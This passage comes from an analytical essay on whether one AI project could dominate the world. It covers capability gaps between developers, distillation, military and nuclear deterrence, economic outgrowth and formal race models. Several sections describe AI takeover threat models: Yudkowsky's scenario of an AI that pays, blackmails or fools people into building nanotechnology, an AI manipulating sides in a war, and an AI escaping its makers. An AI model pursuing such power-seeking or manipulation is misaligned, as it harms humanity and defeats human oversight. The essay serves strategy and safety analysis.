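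One project is less likely to dominate when progress is spread widely. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small fraction of all progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo still thought it possible that one project would pull away. He thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country could plausibly pull ahead, but not a company. When a commenter suggested that society's ways of spreading secrets might not speed up as much as the technology, Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. Another commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the lead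 in ideas after all. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his model "a bit janky".

### How far apart the developers are

The leading American companies have stayed close in capability. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests into one scale, and by late May 2026 the best model from OpenAI had scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. Google took first place in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February and OpenAI again two weeks later. In April, Anthropic and Meta each released a model whose score another company had passed about two months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap, so the exact order means little.

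Chinese developers have usually been further behind. Epoch AI found that since 2023 their models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones since January. Epoch AI had estimated three months the previous October.

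The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. It put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by May 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier. The choice of tests may explain much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses data from 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and the questions may end up in its training data. CAISI's nine benchmarks included two that it thought developers could not have trained on.

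In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, and found that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

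According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint government test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. It was ahead of GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought had probably been the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it is based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

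Reports from the autumn differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at a record low of around 3%. Small percentages can hide large differences in capability. On Epoch AI's scale, Moonshot's best model in May scored about 5% below OpenAI's, but the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored only 21% below that OpenAI model. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on training with American models' outputs.

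Almost all the models in these comparisons have been released. A company that uses its best model privately for three months before releasing it will look three months further behind than it is. Two companies with equally good public models could also have unreleased models that differ widely in quality.

### What narrows the gaps

A developer that publishes a new method can lose its lead, as Alexander warned, because readers can use the method without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. An open-weight release gives away even more, since a rival can start from the finished model.

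Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Meta had fallen behind by mid-2025, when it set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from its main rivals. Its Muse Spark model, released the following April, scored about four points below OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index. Meta also had a lot of money and computing power, so hiring doesn't fully explain its recovery.

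A rival could close the gap by stealing the leader's trained model. It would gain the model's abilities almost at once, whereas the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after stealing bomb designs. But the stolen copy wouldn't include the leader's later improvements, so the gap would reopen if the rival couldn't do research as quickly.

In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's code or parameters. In 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could trade what they had learned. Distillation is a way to do this through ordinary language, which both models use.

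Distillation probably helps more with some skills than others. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than expected from its other results. This would make sense if developers restrict the help their public models give with hacking, because a rival would then have fewer good answers to copy. But the explanation is a guess, and Moonshot may simply have put less work into hacking.

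Distillation also takes time, because a follower has to wait for the release, collect the leading model's answers and train its own model. If that takes three months and capability doubles every year, the follower stays only about 16% behind. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable as the follower by the time the follower has matched the old model. Copying therefore keeps projects close together during a faster takeoff only if copying gets faster too. AI may well speed up the training and the collection of answers, but it can't shorten the wait if the leader decides not to release anything.

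### What could widen them

A developer whose best model can do AI research has a reason to keep that model to itself, because rivals could otherwise distill it or use it for their own research. This is the "going quiet" that Kokotajlo expected.

Using a model privately doesn't necessarily lengthen a project's lead in time. If a rival six months behind builds an equally good model six months later and gets the same help from it, the lead is still six months. The gap in capability grows because both projects are speeding up. Secrecy mainly removes the shared progress that would otherwise shrink the lead, while the leader can still read whatever everyone else publishes.

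The leader's lead grows if it moves from one level of capability to the next faster than its rivals do, and more computing power could make that possible. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to reach the next level, while a rival with fewer computers needs 18. A six-month lead at the first level becomes a 12-month lead at the second. A company with the best product may also earn more and buy more computers, which would widen the gap further. Hanson included this kind of cumulative advantage in his list of factors that could make one competitor much stronger than the rest, and Yudkowsky said it was one of those he thought about most.

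So far, computing power has not determined which project leads. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took seven to eight times as much computing power to train as GPT-5 but scored slightly lower. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released almost six months after GPT-5, took less than a tenth as much as GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and all of the estimates leave out the experiments that come before a final training run. Followers also have an easier job because they already know what can be done, and often roughly how. But a leader whose AI ran its own experiments might get more out of extra computing power than any company has yet.

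The gaps measured in 2026 are small by the standards of the single-winner argument, but they don't rule it out. If takeoff takes a year, several American companies within two months of the leader would go through it together, and Chinese companies seven or eight months behind would enter it before the leader had finished. A two-month lead would be more than enough for one project to go through a week-long takeoff alone.

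## Whether a lead in AI would let one project dominate the world

A project that goes through takeoff alone ends up with a far better AI than anyone else has, but at that point it controls little except its own computers. The argument's third premise is that the AI would let the project dominate everyone else, and the fourth is that this dominance would be permanent.

### What a decisive advantage is

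Bostrom, as Grace reports, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". This is much more than being ahead. A company that leads its market has most of the customers, but its rivals keep trading and inventing. A country with a military edge would win most wars, but some of them would do it more harm than it could bear. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could overcome all its opponents together, with losses it was willing to accept.

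What it takes to dominate the world depends on who the opponents are. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) called the lower threshold a *major strategic advantage*, defined as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI that killed hundreds of millions of people before somebody switched it off would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. Sotala thought an AI might act with only a major advantage if it didn't want to rule the world, perhaps to make itself harder for stronger AIs to defeat.

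*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on AI and international security, sets a stricter standard than Bostrom's. It requires the holder to be able to get its way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. This merges the third premise with the fourth. They are easier to test separately, because a project could conquer the world and lose it ten years later.

### Nanotechnology in a week

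Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the most dramatic early account of how an AI might turn intelligence into power. In his scenario, the AI needs little more than an internet connection. It learns to design proteins that do particular jobs and emails the matching DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. Someone the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled mixes the vials that the laboratories send back. The proteins form a crude machine that can take instructions and build a better machine, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person could do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week.

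Part of the first step has since happened. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most single proteins accurately, and researchers now use AI to design new ones. The prediction work won two DeepMind scientists a Nobel Prize but gave the company no power over anyone. Yudkowsky's AI would have to design a whole working system of proteins unlike any that exists, and get it right with hardly any experiments. After each failed attempt, it would have to wait for another delivery. At three days a round, ten rounds in a row would take a month and a hundred would take ten months, long enough for a rival six months behind to catch up.

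Yudkowsky wrote that this was only a route he could think of, and that a much smarter mind might find a better one. If one route were blocked, such a mind would choose another. That makes the scenario hard to refute, since an objection to any one step leaves the other routes open. But it also means that the scenario gives little reason to expect it to take a week rather than a year. Anyone who expects a week has to believe that thinking can replace almost all of the experiments.

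### Research, weapons and factories

In other accounts, the AI relies more on existing institutions. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group on Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI might use one to gain the others, for example by doing AI research to give itself social skills. But how useful these abilities are depends on how capable everyone else is. Brilliant hacking is less useful if an AI that is nearly as good has already checked the target's defences.

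Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known recent case that a lead in AI could give a decisive military advantage in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main example was the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thought a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

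At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two to three years produces a gap of 20 to 30 years. But the average gap between American and Chinese models is seven months, which at that speed amounts to only about six years of military progress. Progress would have to run at about 34 times its normal speed to turn seven months into 20 years. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. The Gulf War is also an odd model for world domination, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

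In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that any single step in capability would be decisive. A project with an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals with AIs at level 15, but not rivals with AIs at level 29. They also cited work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast factories could make them.

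*T* is the time from the threshold to a decisive strategic advantage. If a project's AI becomes superintelligent in a week but needs two years to build enough drones, *T* is at least two years, unless the project has a quicker way to stop its rivals. A competitor six months behind would then go through its own takeoff long before the leader could prevent it.

Hacking might be quicker, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that cyberattacks have rarely had a very large effect, even in wars involving countries that are good at them. A superintelligence might do much better, but it would still have to keep its victims from repairing their systems, or disarm them by other means before they finished.

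A project could also use another group's army. In the discussion under Grace's post, one commenter cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of a decisive advantage, since a few hundred men defeated millions in each case. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local allies contributed much to the victories. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. It might advise one side in a world war, or manipulate several sides, and somehow end up in charge when the fighting stopped. This route needs far less production, but it works only while the allies misunderstand what they are helping.

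In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposed asking how long each route to dominance would require someone to control the superintelligence. A rogue employee may have control for only a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup for a few days. Neither would have time for routes that depend on building factories, whereas a large government could keep control for years.

### Getting past nuclear weapons

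To dominate the world, a project would have to overcome countries that can destroy cities even while losing a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it can undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI spread gradually through the world's economies, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep up militarily.

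Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could meet this condition. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He mentioned Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted.

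A 99% success rate would be far too low against nuclear weapons, because three warheads out of 300 would still get through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 300, a defender would need about a 99.96% chance of stopping each one.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists further obstacles to disarming a nuclear power. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and it may notice an attempt to disarm it and act first. AI would also help the side hiding its weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives the example of underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine so an attacker can't tell which signal to follow. A decisive lead in finding weapons might therefore be brief, and the leader might not know it had one.

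These obstacles deter only those who mind the retaliation. A government would mind losing three cities, but an unfriendly AI might mind only if the cities contained its computers or power stations, and even then it might accept the loss if it had more elsewhere.

Experts still disagree about whether advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance at all. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers the alternative that it would mostly give destructive power to more people. Many people might then have what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, while nobody had a decisive one. That would be close to Yudkowsky's unanimous case, in which building a Friendly AI first doesn't save anyone.

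### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States did not take over the world between 1945 and 1949, even though it was the only country with nuclear weapons and had by far the largest economy.

While only the United States had nuclear weapons, some Americans and Britons wanted it to launch a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article by Ben Walker based on Bostrom's book, they included the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946. It offered to hand its nuclear capacity to an international agency under the United Nations, and no country could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949, and a few years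 later they had enough warheads to make an American first strike suicidal.

It isn't clear that the United States ever had a decisive advantage. Bostrom thought it did and could have formed a singleton. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong discussion, agreed that it probably did, and thought it could at least have stopped the Soviets from getting the bomb. But a commenter on Grace's post noted that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe.

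The size of the early American nuclear arsenal supports the sceptic. The United States had only around ten bombs in mid-1946, and by the time it had several hundred, the Soviets had tested one. The United States was four years ahead in inventing the weapon, but much less far ahead in having enough of them. An AI project could lose its lead in the same way if it needed years to turn designs into weapons. If it could win by copying software, we could learn much less from the comparison.

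Another contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guessed that the American public would not have accepted killing millions of people except in self-defence, and argued that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the values of whoever holds it. A government that did not care about Soviet or European lives might have been able to dominate the world with the same bombs.

### Why an AI might act where a state did not

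Bostrom expected a superintelligence to hold back less than a human government would, partly because it might be less afraid of risk. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. But suppose an AI values every star equally and expects to get a millionth of them if it lives peacefully with others. A one-in-a-thousand chance of taking them all is worth a thousand times as much to it as living peacefully.

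Whether an AI with a lead would use it to dominate the world depends on the AI's goals. *Superintelligence* lists several things that might hold an AI back. One is a bounded utility function, which limits how good any outcome can be for the AI. If such an AI can get 95% of the maximum by cooperating, it has little reason to risk that for the other 5%. An AI might also be too uncertain about its own position to act, or follow a rule that doesn't tell it to get as much as possible.

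Human conspirators strong enough to seize power may also fear that a smaller group among them will take over afterwards. Dialogue Review argues that an AI doesn't have this problem, because it is one coherent agent. But an AI that ruled the world would probably run as a huge number of copies. If their goals diverged as they learned different things and did different work, the copies could fall into the same sort of infighting.

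The remaining reason is that destroying Soviet cities would have killed enormous numbers of people, whereas a superintelligence might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone. If so, even a fairly scrupulous government might be tempted to use it. But a bloodless victory requires a much larger advantage than a violent one, so a project with a smaller advantage would face much the same choice as the United States did in 1946.

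A government might also lose control of its own AI before achieving dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI will probably have its own goals, which may make it useless for achieving national dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion would increase this danger, and that a country can't gain a decisive advantage from AI it doesn't control.

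This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it does much less to weaken the third premise as Yudkowsky meant it. An AI that escapes from its makers and takes over the world is still a single winner, even though the careless project that built it loses along with everyone else.

### Rivals who strike first

Countries that expect to lose everything if a rival finishes first are unlikely to wait quietly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this, called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. A state that tried to build superintelligence for itself would threaten the others whether or not it kept control of the system, which would give them a reason to sabotage the project. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, the other states could begin with covert sabotage or open cyberattacks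 and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Under the proposal, the threat of such attacks would deter every state from trying.

If the threat works, a project needs both a long lead and a way to protect its computers until it can disarm everyone who might attack them. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is some precedent for such an attack, and a commenter on Grace's post suggested it as a model for stopping a small group from gaining a decisive advantage with AI.

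Deterrence of this kind depends on rivals noticing in time. In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior American officials still didn't believe the result. Modern War Institute points out that there would probably be no equivalent evidence of superintelligence, which might first exist inside an ordinary-looking data centre. IAPS thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, although an unexpected breakthrough might take it by surprise. A takeoff lasting a week would leave rivals hardly any time to do either.

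Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought deterrence might delay AI but would not stop it permanently. As algorithms and chips improved, a project could eventually do without the enormous data centres that are easy to find and bomb. A leading project might also use its own AIs to fix its security flaws. If sabotage and hacking no longer worked, rivals would have only missiles left, and might strike a building because they were wrong about what was inside.

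Rival governments can also be wrong about how much power a lead in AI would bring. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the word *trampling* for their fear that a country with an AI-enabled decisive advantage will undermine their survival. A government that fears this may attack the leader even if the leader's AI would never have provided such an advantage. Doubts about the third premise therefore make everyone safer only if other governments share them.

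### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might get a decisive advantage without attacking anybody. Tom Davidson considered this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson thought growth might then keep speeding up, and modelled it as

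*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the bigger country grows faster.

Suppose two separate economies start with 60% and 40% of world output. Under the equation, the larger economy's output becomes infinite at a particular date, which is impossible in reality. The table shows what happens before that date.

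| Share of the time to that date | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. Davidson concluded that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thought the leading AI country might reach that share, since Britain's share of the world economy grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. It would also have to replace foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines make advanced chips. Davidson thought a country might accept its output temporarily falling to a third if its economy would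 soon be doubling every few weeks.

Davidson found the spread of technology a stronger objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company with superintelligent AI would want to sell the AI's services abroad, for example to a German manufacturer. The AI would then help German workers build better robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next ones. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thought a group of allies trying to exclude authoritarian countries was most likely to make that effort.

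A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay expected much less technology to spread. If AIs did all the secret research, no human employees would know enough to leak it, and a rival couldn't place a human spy among the researchers. Even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, might outgrow the rest of the world unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. But Davidson's example concerns technology that companies sell openly, so secrecy would only partly prevent technology from spreading.

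Davidson thought a single company was less likely to succeed, but did not rule it out. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, which he put at about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If each doubling took a year, as he had estimated for the period just after AI could do all human jobs, it would need nearly nine years. He later decided that the company's AI might by then be much more advanced and that faster doubling was more plausible. While it grew, the company would have to keep its own government from stepping in.

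### Whether a victory would last

Past rulers depended on people who could disobey them, and every ruler eventually died. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would remove most such limits on a dictator. Robotic soldiers and police would never mutiny, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty. An AI ruler might not need a successor, and a copy could replace it if something destroyed its computers.

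A lead in technology might not last by itself. Davidson pointed out that the leader must slow down as it nears the limits of what technology can do, which gives everyone else a chance to catch up. The leader could keep its advantage by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with a temporary lead could claim most of the rest and remain far richer even after others had learned to build the same machines. It might not get everything, because rivals who saw what was happening would want their share.

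A singleton doesn't have to eliminate every other AI. One commenter on Grace's post suggested that it could let others do as they liked while limiting how powerful they became. Another objected that a hidden AI might survive for thousands of years, or leave in a spacecraft at nearly the speed of light. The singleton would have to find such an AI before it grew strong enough to matter.

A dominant group could also split. Davidson imagined 100 equally rich people, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. He thought a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, or that its members might use AI to make promises they couldn't break. A single government could hold together more easily because it could stop part of its country from splitting off. A dominant AI would have to keep its goals the same through every redesign.

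An unfriendly AI could cause human extinction without dominating the world for long, since extinction would be permanent even if the AI broke down a week later. A careful project trying to protect humanity permanently has a much harder task, because it has to keep dangerous AIs from succeeding for as long as anyone can build them. Evidence that lasting domination is difficult therefore weakens the hope that one Friendly AI could make the world safe more than it weakens the fear that one unfriendly AI could destroy it.

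## Race models and whether an unsafe AI counts as a win

If the first project to finish could dominate all the others, each project has reason to care about little except finishing first. Suppose two companies are level, and one can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by skipping some safety tests. If the winner gets 55% of the market and the loser 45%, skipping the tests raises the company's expected share by one percentage point. If the winner gets everything, skipping them raises it by ten points, even though the tests are just as useful.

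Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s. The loser of a patent race usually loses no more than it spent on research, but in a race to build powerful AI, an accident by the winner could also ruin the losers.

### An arms race with accidents

In 2011 Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong considered how governments might behave in such a race. Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, and Armstrong later joined the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford.

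They doubted that drones and other AI weapons would upset the balance between the leading powers, because a state slightly behind in technology could still deter an attack with older weapons. They thought the military value of AI lay in faster research, which could turn a lead of a few months into a lead of many generations of technology. Countries have held much longer leads before. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, although Britain, the third, had taken part in the Manhattan Project.

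Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is dangerous mainly when somebody uses it, a powerful AI might cause a catastrophe during development. Because the catastrophe would harm everyone while the benefits of finishing first would go to one state, each state had a reason to accept more risk than was good for the world. For example, giving an AI more computing power would speed up its research but leave people unable to supervise it in detail. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or cavalier governments to take the lead.

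They thought that states had more to gain from an AI treaty than from nuclear arms control, but that the treaty would be harder to enforce. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which are hard to monitor, and a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has a *capability* *c* and chooses a level of *safety* *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The risk of disaster depends on the winner's precautions alone, because no other team's AI runs.

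Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so we can express a team's lead as a fraction of the time complete safety would take. If complete safety takes ten months, a team that is 0.2 ahead in capability has a two-month lead.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*, or how much it minds that rival's victory. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

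Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. It therefore compares two payoffs:

- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower.
- If it overtakes, its own AI works with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, and that is also its payoff.

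The follower has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1, which is the paper's formula. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Capability gap | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
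| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so it spends exactly its two-month lead on precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, so it can spend four months on precautions although it is only two months ahead. The follower could overtake it by taking fewer precautions, but would rather let the leader win than take the extra risk.

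Only the follower's enmity affects this calculation, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A leader can therefore gain more time for safety by making the follower less afraid of its victory.

The model is too simple for these figures to be forecasts. It assumes that taking half the precautions gives half the safety, and that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Later writers changed the second assumption, and an argument between Yudkowsky and one of his critics was largely about the first.

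### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

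| | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other two situations and is usually safer. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and two teams that know they are nearly level will each cut corners to get ahead. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has less reason to do either. Armstrong and colleagues called this result surprising. They thought developers in 2013 were roughly in this position, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

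Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so the leader of a crowded race has less time for safety. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

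*Racing to the Precipice* recommended merging teams and building trust between them. More recent work supports the worry about having many competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

### Adding luck

In real research, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a measure of *decisiveness*, or how reliably a small advantage wins the race. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the value given by the earlier formula, the gap divided by enmity.

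More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because cutting corners more reliably improved a side's chance of winning. Luck also changed how information affected the danger. In one example with high enmity, letting both sides see each other's capabilities increased the danger only when decisiveness was above 6. Below that, it reduced the danger, because states that found they were far apart in capability competed less.

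Emery-Xu and colleagues then changed their model so that the loser's AI could also cause disasters. Teams that knew nothing about capabilities became less careful, because a winning team's precautions now did less to protect the world. This version may be closer to a gradual takeoff, in which several developers run powerful systems at once.

The follower is the dangerous party in most of these models, and people seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This suggests that competition can make people take risks for reasons other than a taste for risk, though we can't infer from a simple game how a government would behave.

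The laggard's level of hostility also matters. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states that must decide whether to use a technology before they have learned to limit its dangers, a moderately hostile laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Sharing the prize and sharing the research

If enmity makes races dangerous, giving the loser part of the prize should make them safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added such a scheme to Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Under a windfall clause, every developer promises to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI.

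Suppose the teams have an enmity of 1 and promise half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits. Their effective enmity falls to 0.5, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 doubles its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If they value the donations 40% less than their own profits, the leader's safety rises only to 0.32. Bova and colleagues found that developers had the most to gain from joining such an agreement when the race was most dangerous.

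They suggested the clause should take effect only if every competitor signed, so that no developer would give up profits while its rivals kept theirs. But a developer with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the promise, and no court could make it pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledged this problem and hoped developers would have a strong enough incentive to find a credible way to commit. The clause is easier to enforce against a winner that is merely very rich, but that kind of win was also less frightening to begin with.

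Sharing research has a less certain effect. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that publishing source code and scientific results could make the competition to develop advanced AI closer. That would make it more likely that a developer could not win while using any safety method that "incurs a delay or limits performance". The phrase covers both a one-time delay and an ongoing loss of performance.

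This is because, in the earlier formula, the leader's safety shrinks towards zero as the gap does, unless the follower has no enmity. Bostrom noted that openness might also keep a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI, which could reduce enmity. The race gets safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the gap. If openness cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.05 and enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

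Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals. A published safety method can help every competitor, and if it makes precautions quicker to take, the leader also has to give up less time.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

In the original model, a team with an enmity of 1 values defeat and disaster equally, at 0, so even a 5% chance of a safe victory is worth taking. Teams race because they dislike losing as much as disaster, even though none of them considers an unsafe AI a win.

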